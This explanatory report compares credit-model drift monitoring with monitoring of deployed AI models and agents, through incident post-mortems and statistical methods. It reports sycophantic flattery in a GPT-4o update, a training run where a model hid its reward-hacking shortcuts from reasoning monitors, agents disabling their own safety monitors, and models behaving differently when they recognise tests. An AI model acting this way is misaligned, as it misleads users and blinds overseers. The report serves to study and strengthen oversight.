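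Much of the forest's error may come from how the researchers counted its predictions. They added up the logit's probabilities of default, but they counted a loan as a default for the forest only if more than 70% of the trees voted that way. If 1,000 identical loans each have a 10% chance of default, the logit predicts 100 defaults. The forest gives every loan the same vote, so it predicts either zero defaults or 1,000.

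Kiefer and Mayock chose the 70% cut-off using loans from 2004 and kept it for every year, which creates much the same problem as the fixed fraud threshold. A forest trained on 2007 loans, the worst in the data, predicted only 543 defaults among the 2015 purchase loans, when 9,619 defaulted. They found that training the forest without rebalancing the data made it even less accurate, but a fairer test would have turned the votes into calibrated probabilities.

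Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested ranking instead in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, a Bank for International Settlements study of about 344,000 loans that a Chinese online lender made between May and September 2017. On 17 November that year, China's central bank unexpectedly proposed tighter rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system). Many risky borrowers could no longer get credit, and the lender's default rate rose by about three percentage points by the end of December.

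The researchers compared three ways of ranking the borrowers:

- the lender's own machine-learning score, built from decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.639 over the whole period
- a logistic regression on the same 20 variables, including phone use and online shopping, had 0.607
- a logistic regression on only the 13 variables a bank would typically have had 0.594

Before the shock, the machine-learning score and the 20-variable regression ranked borrowers about equally well. All three models got worse afterwards, but the machine-learning score declined least and then ranked borrowers best. Gambacorta and colleagues suggest that it captured non-linear relations that mattered more under stress. The gap also widened when they fitted the regressions on loans from 2015 and 2016.

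The main test put the machine-learning score at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted the regressions on the same loans they used for testing. The lender had also used its score to reject applicants, which usually makes a score look worse on those who remain. But the lender had trained the score on more data, chosen the 20 variables to suit it, and possibly drawn on its staff's experience. The score's advantage after the shock was probably real, but may not have come entirely from the model's flexibility.

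The two studies don't contradict each other, because Kiefer and Mayock measured calibration rather than ranking. The Chinese study followed existing loans for some months after a single shock, while the mortgage study compared loans made up to 12 years apart. The mortgage data also contained relatively few variables, most of which probably affect risk in one direction. Random forests have less of an advantage on such data.

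Models built from decision trees also behave differently outside the range of their training data, because they treat any value above the highest in that data like the highest one. Such a model, if trained on unemployment of up to 9.9%, would have treated April 2020's 14.7% as roughly 9.9%. With Barnes and colleagues' coefficient of 0.45, that would have cut the predicted rise in card delinquency from 5.0 points to 2.9. The lower prediction would have been more accurate in 2020, but only because government support kept people paying. In a depression without such support, the same limit would make the model underestimate losses.

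Flexible models can also learn more of the patterns specific to an unrepresentative period. In Breeden's tests, training on uncorrected pandemic data hurt boosted trees more than logistic regression. A lender using a complex model could therefore run a logistic regression beside it and compare how the two rank applicants and what default rates they predict. If the results start to diverge for a group of applicants, the lender can investigate that group before any of its loans go bad.

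## How changes in deployed AI systems were noticed

In most of the finance cases, the model stayed much the same while borrowers, markets or reporting rules changed around it. A company that runs an AI system also changes the system itself, sometimes several times a month. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of changes that went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Their tests had mostly looked fine, and much of the evidence of problems came from users.

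### What can change after release

Behavioural drift is a change over time in what a deployed AI system does in comparable situations. It can come from changes the operator makes or from the way people use the system.

| What changes | Example | Do the operator's release records show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 | Yes |
| Instructions, settings or tools | A word limit on Claude's answers to programmers in April 2026 | Yes |
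| Software that serves the model | Claude requests going to the wrong servers in August 2025 | Yes, but it may look like routine maintenance |
| Users and their requests | More people asking ChatGPT for personal advice | No |
| Accumulated memory | Stored notes about a user that make flattery worse | No |

An AI operator with a dated record of its releases can check whether a rise in complaints followed a recent change. Banks had no similar record of when subprime lenders stopped asking applicants hard questions.

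The arrival of new users is closer to data drift. If more people ask for personal advice, a slight tendency to flatter may do more harm even though the model answers as it always did. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

Memory is harder to classify, because an assistant that stores notes from earlier conversations can answer the same question differently in June than in January, even if the operator has released nothing in between. OpenAI has seen memory worsen flattery in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. An operator that tests only with new accounts would miss this drift.

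A fault present since release can be mistaken for drift when someone discovers it later. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this at release because the relevant test didn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when staff began using a model on long tasks. The company's earlier tests had not covered these failures, and it paused access while it built new tests.

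An operator can check whether a fault is new by giving the original and current versions of the system the same inputs. If both have the fault, it was there from the start, and going back to the original won't help. This test requires the operator to have kept the old model, its instructions and its serving software in working order.

Old records can also help reveal problems that were missed earlier. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered a serious incident that its first search had missed, from a test run the previous January. It then searched about 481 million stored transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The transcripts came from tests, but the same method would work for deployed systems.

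### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes to this process, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

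Before the release, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the new version.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because its results relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ones. This is a bit like testing a credit model on the loans used to build it. Looking at the results for vulnerable users separately might not have helped either, because users may well press thumbs-up when the model has just praised their rash plan.

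OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI probably noticed so quickly because the change was conspicuous and the company was already looking for problems.

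The testers were right this time, but one case can't show how much weight such doubts deserve. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. It still promised to block future launches on the basis of such judgements, even when the metrics look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users had less information to explain the change in ChatGPT's manner.

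### Three server faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025 Claude's answers got worse for some users although Anthropic had not retrained the models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in its serving systems:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it much worse, and by 31 August the share peaked at 16%.
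- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers made very unlikely words or characters probable. Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in English answers.
- Also from about 25 August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault that sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

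Anthropic's tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final answer may record a success. Another was that most requests were unaffected, which diluted the change in the overall failure rate. For example, if requests normally fail 10% of the time but 30% of the time on the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of them would raise the overall failure rate to only 10.16%. At the peak, when 16% of requests were affected, the rate would be 13.2%.

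Averages across all requests hid the misrouting, as pooling had hidden problems in particular mortgage vintages. Users could still notice it because the misrouting was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others got none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

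The reports were still confusing because the three faults had different symptoms and affected different models. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to link them to recent changes, and that day's traffic change looked routine. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. These limits protect users but make the company more dependent on complaints.

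Detailed reports from users helped Anthropic find the faults, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident. The company reversed the faulty changes and added a check for unexpected characters. It also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers customers use. It reversed the word-selection change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the fault on that model.

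### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later users complained again, this time mainly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three separate causes, but these were in the product around the model, and one was a deliberate change.

On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude did before answering, because long waits could make the program look frozen. Anthropic had seen a slight loss of quality in its tests and judged the extra speed worth it. Users disagreed, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. A better drift monitor would have added little, since the company already knew about the loss and had underestimated how much users would mind.

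The second change, introduced on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning once from any Claude Code session that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning at every later turn, so the agent had less and less of a record of why it had chosen its current approach. Users saw it repeat itself and choose tools oddly. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

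Finally, on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The complaints had prompted an investigation, in which engineers removed lines from the system prompt and ran a wider set of tests to see what each line did. One test showed that the new instruction lowered performance by 3%, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

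One user produced much better evidence than an ordinary complaint. Stella Laurenzo analysed records of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. An operator can measure that shift without waiting to learn whether the finished software works. It isn't proof of drift, because a change in the kind of work people give the agent could produce the same pattern. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, though the symptoms match closely.

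Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version as customers. It also promised wider tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and slower rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

### How long the companies took

The table shows the number of days from the start of each change to the first fix. Some of these fixes did not reach all of the affected users or models.

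| Change | Start | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unexpected characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty word selection | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
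| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The median is 10 days, while lenders usually wait a year or more to check an approval model. Neither company describes an automated alarm as the first sign of trouble in any of these cases.

This sample probably makes detection look faster than it usually is. Companies write post-mortems only about problems somebody noticed, much as lenders have repayment records only for applicants they accepted. A change that makes an agent slightly worse at a task few people check may never lead to a complaint or a post-mortem.

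A large change can go unnoticed if nobody has a reason to measure it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and other creatures in metaphors. No failing test or unusual training metric pointed to the problem. Counting the word "goblin" would have revealed it, since mentions rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

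The cause was a reward that favoured such metaphors in training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Splitting the figures by personality would have pointed to the source. Further training spread the metaphors to other modes, and OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026.

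Some complaints about a deployed system have no single cause, so an operator can't resolve them by reversing one release. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, after users said it had got worse. The team found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. It blamed several small faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that the agent can continue.

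### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

In a case Google disclosed in October 2026, counting would not have been enough because the easiest thing to count had become misleading. The case occurred in a small training run that was not part of any production model, so it is not an example of drift in deployment. It is still directly relevant to monitoring because many operators look for misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

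Models in training sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

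Google's researchers compared the model's reasoning with its solutions. According to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

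If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the figures work out as follows for every 100 shortcuts at the start.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but a monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have shown a 61% improvement. Credit scores similarly made many borrowers look safer in 2020.

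In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though two small runs can't show how common the effect is. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning can fail even without any such penalty. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its 2026 test incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An agent may also interfere with the monitoring itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

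## Measuring drift in an AI agent's behaviour

In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic described, much of the evidence that an AI system had got worse came from users. Lenders can look for such changes without waiting for complaints. They compare current cases with a reference distribution, check outcomes, follow vintages, examine segments separately and run a rival model beside the one in use. An operator can apply all five methods to an AI agent, but most need changes, mainly because an agent's worst actions are rare and nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure.

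Below, a run is one task from start to finish, and an action is one step in it, such as reading a file. Researchers use "drift" to mean either a change from one month's runs to the next or an agent going wrong during a single run. Lenders' methods were designed for the first kind.

### Comparing actions with a reference

Lenders calculate the population stability index (PSI) on borrowers' scores, and an operator can calculate it on the mix of an agent's actions. Suppose the mix shifts like this after an update.

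| Action | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60% | 58% | 0.001 |
| Editing | 25% | 25% | 0.000 |
| Running commands | 10% | 12% | 0.004 |
| Asking a person | 4% | 2% | 0.014 |
| Changing permissions | 1% | 3% | 0.022 |
| PSI | | | 0.040 |

The agent's PSI of 0.04 is well below the customary limit of 0.1, so it passes as stable, even though it now changes permissions three times as often and asks for help half as often. If the extra permission changes had replaced only reading, permission changes would have had to reach about 6% of actions before the PSI hit 0.1. A tenfold rise in an action that normally happens once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.002 to the PSI.

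Switching to a different formula doesn't help. Many proposed agent monitors use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and ranges from 0 to 1. In this example it is 0.007. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) combines it with a measure of rule-breaking, with a 40% weight on the divergence, so this shift would add 0.003 to the combined score. All these measures treat a permission change as no more serious than a file read.

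A rare, serious action therefore needs its own count test. In 500 actions, the operator expects five permission changes and sees 15. If actions were independent, a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 4,000 such samples. A significance test on the whole distribution would also detect this shift, since the test statistic is 500 × 0.040 = 20, above the cut-off of 9.5 for five categories. But if the operator sorted actions into 50 categories, the chance of detecting the same shift would fall from about 97% to just over half, because random changes in the other categories would obscure it.

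Count tests have a drawback too, because running more of them makes a false alarm more likely. If an operator tests ten rare actions at the 5% level, an unchanged agent has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) makes this kind of correction when monitoring an agent's tool calls and transaction outcomes side by side.

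*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent's behaviour can move far from its baseline without the agent ever attempting anything forbidden. An operator who sees no alarms from a rule checker therefore has only weak evidence that the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

The mix of actions can also change for good reasons, such as a new kind of task. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design from model-risk staff at Barclays, keeps a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues. This is sensible, but it leaves less data for each baseline.

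The size of the reference sample also matters. In *Recursive Governance*, Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose monitoring an agent's written reasoning, because an agent might keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them change. They convert the reasoning from each run into a list of 128 numbers and compare the average of the latest 100 runs with the average of a reference sample of 500 approved runs.

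An alarm threshold should be set using samples of the same sizes the monitor compares in use, here 500 runs and 100. Splitting the 500 approved runs in half and measuring how far apart the halves are makes the threshold too low. The random variance of that comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, while comparing 500 runs with 100 gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012. In a simulation, a threshold set by splitting the runs flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents instead of the intended 5%, and drawing random samples of 500 and 100 fixed the problem. An agent's written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer, as Google's experiment with unmentioned shortcuts illustrates.

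### Actions in one run are not independent

The count test above assumed that each action was independent evidence, but an agent's actions depend on what it has already done. An agent that misreads a task at the start may make ten related mistakes, and one that has to repair a shared folder may change permissions on ten files in a row. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how early variation spreads through the rest of a run and makes ordinary error estimates too small.

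The formula for correlated loan defaults also applies to an agent's actions. If each run has m actions and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of a count is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the actions were independent. Suppose the 500 actions came from 25 runs of 20 actions, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is then 6.7, so the 500 actions carry about as much information as 75 independent ones. Dividing the test statistic of 20 by 6.7 gives about 3, far below the cut-off of 9.5.

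The simplest fix is to count runs that contain at least one permission change. The operator then has 25 observations, which may be too few to support any conclusion. Runs can also be correlated, for example if they share a memory or use the same faulty server.

### How many runs to audit

Lenders record every payment, so they can check the outcome of nearly every loan. Someone has to read through an agent's run to detect many kinds of failure, so the operator can check only a sample of runs.

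Suppose 0.1% of runs normally contain a serious failure and the operator wants to notice a rise to 0.3%. The square root of a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the failure rate, which gives a simple formula for the number of runs:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / [4 × (√p₁ − √p₀)²]

Here p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ is the higher one. The 1.645 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when testing only for a rise, and the 0.842 sets the chance of catching a real rise at 80%. The formula gives about 2,900 runs, which would take about 480 hours to read at ten minutes each.

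| Normal failure rate | Higher rate to detect | Audited runs needed | Expected failures, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 290 | 2.9 and 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,900 | 2.9 and 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,000 | 9 and 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 29,000 | 2.9 and 8.7 |

The formula slightly overstates the chance of catching the rise, because failures come in whole numbers. With 2,900 runs, the operator has to set the alarm at seven failures to keep false alarms below 5%, and then catches the rise 76% of the time. The formula also assumes that the normal failure rate is known. If the operator has to estimate that rate from an equally large sample of older runs, each sample needs about 5,800 runs.

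An operator can reduce the work by having software flag suspicious runs for people to read. But it must still audit some of the runs the software passed. Otherwise it won't find out which problems the software missed, just as lenders don't find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

### Testing every week

These calculations are for a single test. An operator that runs a 5% test every week on an unchanged agent has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Staff who have investigated several false alarms may well start to ignore alarms.

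The CUSUM, or cumulative sum, is an old method from factory quality control that was designed for repeated checks. It keeps a running total of failures above an allowance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ reaches h

Here xₜ is the number of failures in week t, k is the weekly allowance and h is the alarm level. The total can't drop below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't hide a later rise in failures.

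Suppose the operator audits 1,000 runs a week, normally finds one failure, and wants to detect a rise to three. A good choice of k is (3 − 1) / ln 3 = 1.8, which rounds to 2. With the alarm level at 4, weekly counts of 1, 0, 2, 4, 3 and 3 give totals of 0, 0, 0, 2, 3 and 4, so the alarm goes off in the sixth week. The table compares this rule with simple weekly limits, assuming that failures are independent.

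| Alarm rule | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a rise to three a week |
|---|---|---|
| Four or more failures in a week | 53 weeks | 2.8 weeks |
| Five or more failures in a week | 273 weeks | 5.4 weeks |
| CUSUM total reaches 4 | 538 weeks | 4.4 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the rise a week sooner than the limit of five, with about half as many false alarms. It is slower than the limit of four, so an operator worried about a sudden large jump could use both a CUSUM and a high weekly limit.

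### What counts as a failure

AI agents have no agreed outcome comparable to default in credit, where anyone reviewing an account would say that a borrower who is 90 days behind has defaulted. For example, an agent that oversteps its permissions to finish a task has succeeded if the standard is task completion, but failed if the standard is staying within its permissions.

Judges may agree that something went wrong but disagree about why. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) had three AI judges examine 600 runs in which agents had exceeded their authority. By majority vote, 85% of the first violations helped the agent with its task and showed no sign of being a reaction to an error. But the judges' agreement score on the reasons for the failures was only 0.085, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If an operator tracked those reasons from month to month,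 the changes would mostly reflect how the judges classified failures rather than how the agent behaved.

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studies Zara, a voice and video agent that conducts tens of thousands of job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches for issues such as pauses, interruptions and frozen video.

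The average score hardly moved, but a second, stricter reviewer had joined in May and taken over about half of the work. On the same batches, this reviewer scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. After adjusting for this, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Between early May and early August, the agent improved by 0.48, while the change of reviewers lowered the average by 0.34.

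A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because the stricter reviewer flagged critical failures in fewer recordings (2.0%) than the other reviewer did (5.0%). The reviewers disagreed most about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and very little about whether the video had frozen.

Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because both reviewers scored recordings in every batch once the second had joined. They recommend this overlap to anyone who evaluates agents, and would treat a new version of an AI judge as a new reviewer. An operator that upgrades its judge should therefore have the old and new versions score some of the same runs.

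They also checked the result against support tickets, which don't depend on the reviewers. Complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues. This is evidence of the improvement but not proof, because the mix of applicants also changed. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted in August, and referred applicants may be more or less likely to complain than others.

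### Release dates, segments and a rival version

An operator can group runs by agent version, much as lenders group loans by vintage. This often works better than it does for loans, because most runs end within hours, so the operator doesn't have to wait a year for a group to mature.

But release dates don't capture every change. Zara's software had three relevant releases during the study, and Zhang and Esposito found that its reliability also changed materially between them. A supplier can alter a model without changing its name, and some settings may not be recorded in the release log. An operator should therefore also compare calendar weeks within each release.

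An agent with memory adds a third date, the start of the user's account. An operator can separate the effect of the release from that of the account's age, at least in a test, by running an old release with a new account. Lenders can't fully separate the effects of a loan's age, its vintage and the calendar month.

Zhang and Esposito also estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. If the estimate of an agent's reliability has variance P₀ just after a review, and that variance grows by q each week, its standard deviation reaches D, the size of a change the operator cares about, after (D² − P₀) / q weeks. For Zara, this took about five weeks, with D set to the largest change at any release. They call this figure imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. In their model, if a review's sampling error is small compared with the drift between reviews, the best interval between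 reviews is proportional to 1/√q, so an agent with four times the q needs reviews twice as often.

Comparing segments helps detect faults that affect only some users or tasks. Marín and Chaudhary compare each segment with all the others, using a test for the difference between two proportions. Suppose a segment has eight failures in 200 runs and the rest have 18 in 1,800. Under their test, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about one in 5,000. An exact calculation from the counts gives about one in 340. If the operator is watching 20 segments and divides a 5% significance level equally among them, the threshold is one in 400, so the gap counts as significant under their test but not under the exact calculation. With so few failures, the operator should use the exact calculation.

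A rival version is harder to run for an agent than for a credit model. A lender can calculate a second credit score for every applicant without changing anything, but a second agent working on the same task might send the customer a second email. Richard and colleagues describe a frozen twin, a copy of the system as originally approved, to which the operator periodically gives a sample of live inputs. Recorded tool responses can replace real ones, but only until the twin does something the live agent didn't, because there is no recorded response for that action. The comparison therefore works best for the early steps of a run.

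### Giving the agent the same task again

An operator can store a task and its starting conditions, then run an agent on them again after every change. If the results differ by more than chance, a change in users can't be the cause. Lenders have no comparable test, because they can't take a borrower from 2019 and see how the same person would repay in 2026.

The operator first has to find out how much results vary when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on two models for this purpose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, made it part of a full procedure:

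1. Write questions that reveal one tendency, such as whether a model turns down access it doesn't need. Kaplan used 30 questions, each in six wordings.
2. Ask the same version everything twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance. In 40 such checks, the difference was statistically significant in two, which is what a 5% test should give.
3. Ask the changed version the same questions and compare the answers question by question.
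4. Work out the margin of error from the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, since answers to different wordings of one question are related.
5. Report the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors.

For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, the test could detect a change as small as about 3 percentage points. For models with more variable answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so a better AI judge would have helped very little.

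These tests therefore detect a general shift in behaviour well, but they are nearly useless for detecting a failure that rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of runs. The operator still has to audit the agent's real work to catch that.

Kaplan tested the method by training a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model declined self-serving options, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

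| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning switched on | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged with reasoning on but was 30 points worse with it off. An operator that tested only with reasoning on and later turned reasoning down, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, could release a change its tests had missed. Stored tasks should therefore cover every setting customers use.

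Unlike borrowers, who hardly ever respond to being watched, an agent may recognize a test and behave better than it does in real work. Drift was no smaller on Kaplan's most test-like questions than on the others, so recognition probably didn't distort these results much, though Kaplan doesn't rule it out. In a case he cites, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested. Stored tasks copied from real work should be harder to recognize than invented questions. If results on stored tasks look fine while audits of live runs show worsening behaviour, the operator has reason to doubt the tests.

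The form of the test also affects the result. Kaplan describes earlier work in which extra safety training made a model look well behaved in chat, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted as an agent.

### Experiments that created the drift they detected

Several experiments in 2026 report high detection rates, but in most of them the researchers introduced the drift themselves. This is a fair way to check whether a detector works at all, though it gives much less evidence of how early the detector would warn of drift in real use.

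de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, compared two monitors in a simulation at the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab. One watched the whole distribution of actions, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The other watched only the frequency of a prohibited action. Both saw 400 decisions at each step, sorted into eight categories, and both had thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 5%. The researchers ran 200 episodes of 300 steps and introduced drift into half of them.

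The action monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the prohibited action passed 10% of decisions, compared with 12 for the outcome monitor. For the first 70 steps of the drift, however, the researchers changed only the mix of harmless actions, which gave the outcome monitor nothing to detect. The prohibited action began to rise after that, so the 53-step advantage depends largely on how long the researchers made the first phase. If an agent started misusing permissions without any earlier change in its habits, most of the advantage would disappear. The agents were also simple decision rules, not language models. The researchers acknowledge these limitations and claim only that action monitoring can warn earlier when harmless behaviour changes first.

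*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts when an AI agent is heading for a violation, such as reading customer records and then emailing them outside the company. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet in a simulated workplace. After every action, the monitor updates three facts: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These facts put the run at one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. The researchers used past runs to estimate the chance of moving between levels at each step, separately for four kinds of task. The monitor uses those estimates to calculate the chance of a violation in the next few steps and raises an alarm if it is too high.

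The dataset contained 357 runs of 40 tasks, and the monitor was tested on 72 of those runs. It caught 36 of the 38 runs with violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI judge that assessed one action at a time caught 52.6% of the runs with violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

These figures are less impressive once the runs are split by type of task.

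| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, regardless of what the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). This rule is about as accurate as the monitor. The monitor's predictions may still be useful for choosing when to step in, but these results don't show that it can tell a dangerous run from a safe one on the same type of task.

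The labels marking which runs were violations also favour the monitor, because they were based on the same kind of rules it uses. Those rules didn't take account of what an email contained, so an agent that properly removed the private details before sending a summary could still have been marked as leaking data.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where violations should be rarer. If 10 of 1,000 runs led to a violation and the monitor kept the same accuracy, it would flag about nine of those 10 runs and about 117 safe ones.

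Other studies created more of what they measured. Wang and colleagues reported that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios and logs and then judged the results. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor correctly classified all 17 of its agents, but the agents were randomly generated numbers, with a large shift added for seven of the agents. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested its detector on 100 prompts the researchers wrote to represent good and bad behaviour. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) calculated the PSI for datasets the researchers had deliberately altered.

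| Study | What it examined | Where the drift came from |
|---|---|---|
| de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues | Simulated decision rules | Built into the simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | Logs written by Gemini | Written into the scenarios |
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | Randomly generated numbers | Added to seven of 17 agents |
| Kaplan | Two open models | Training on harmful advice |
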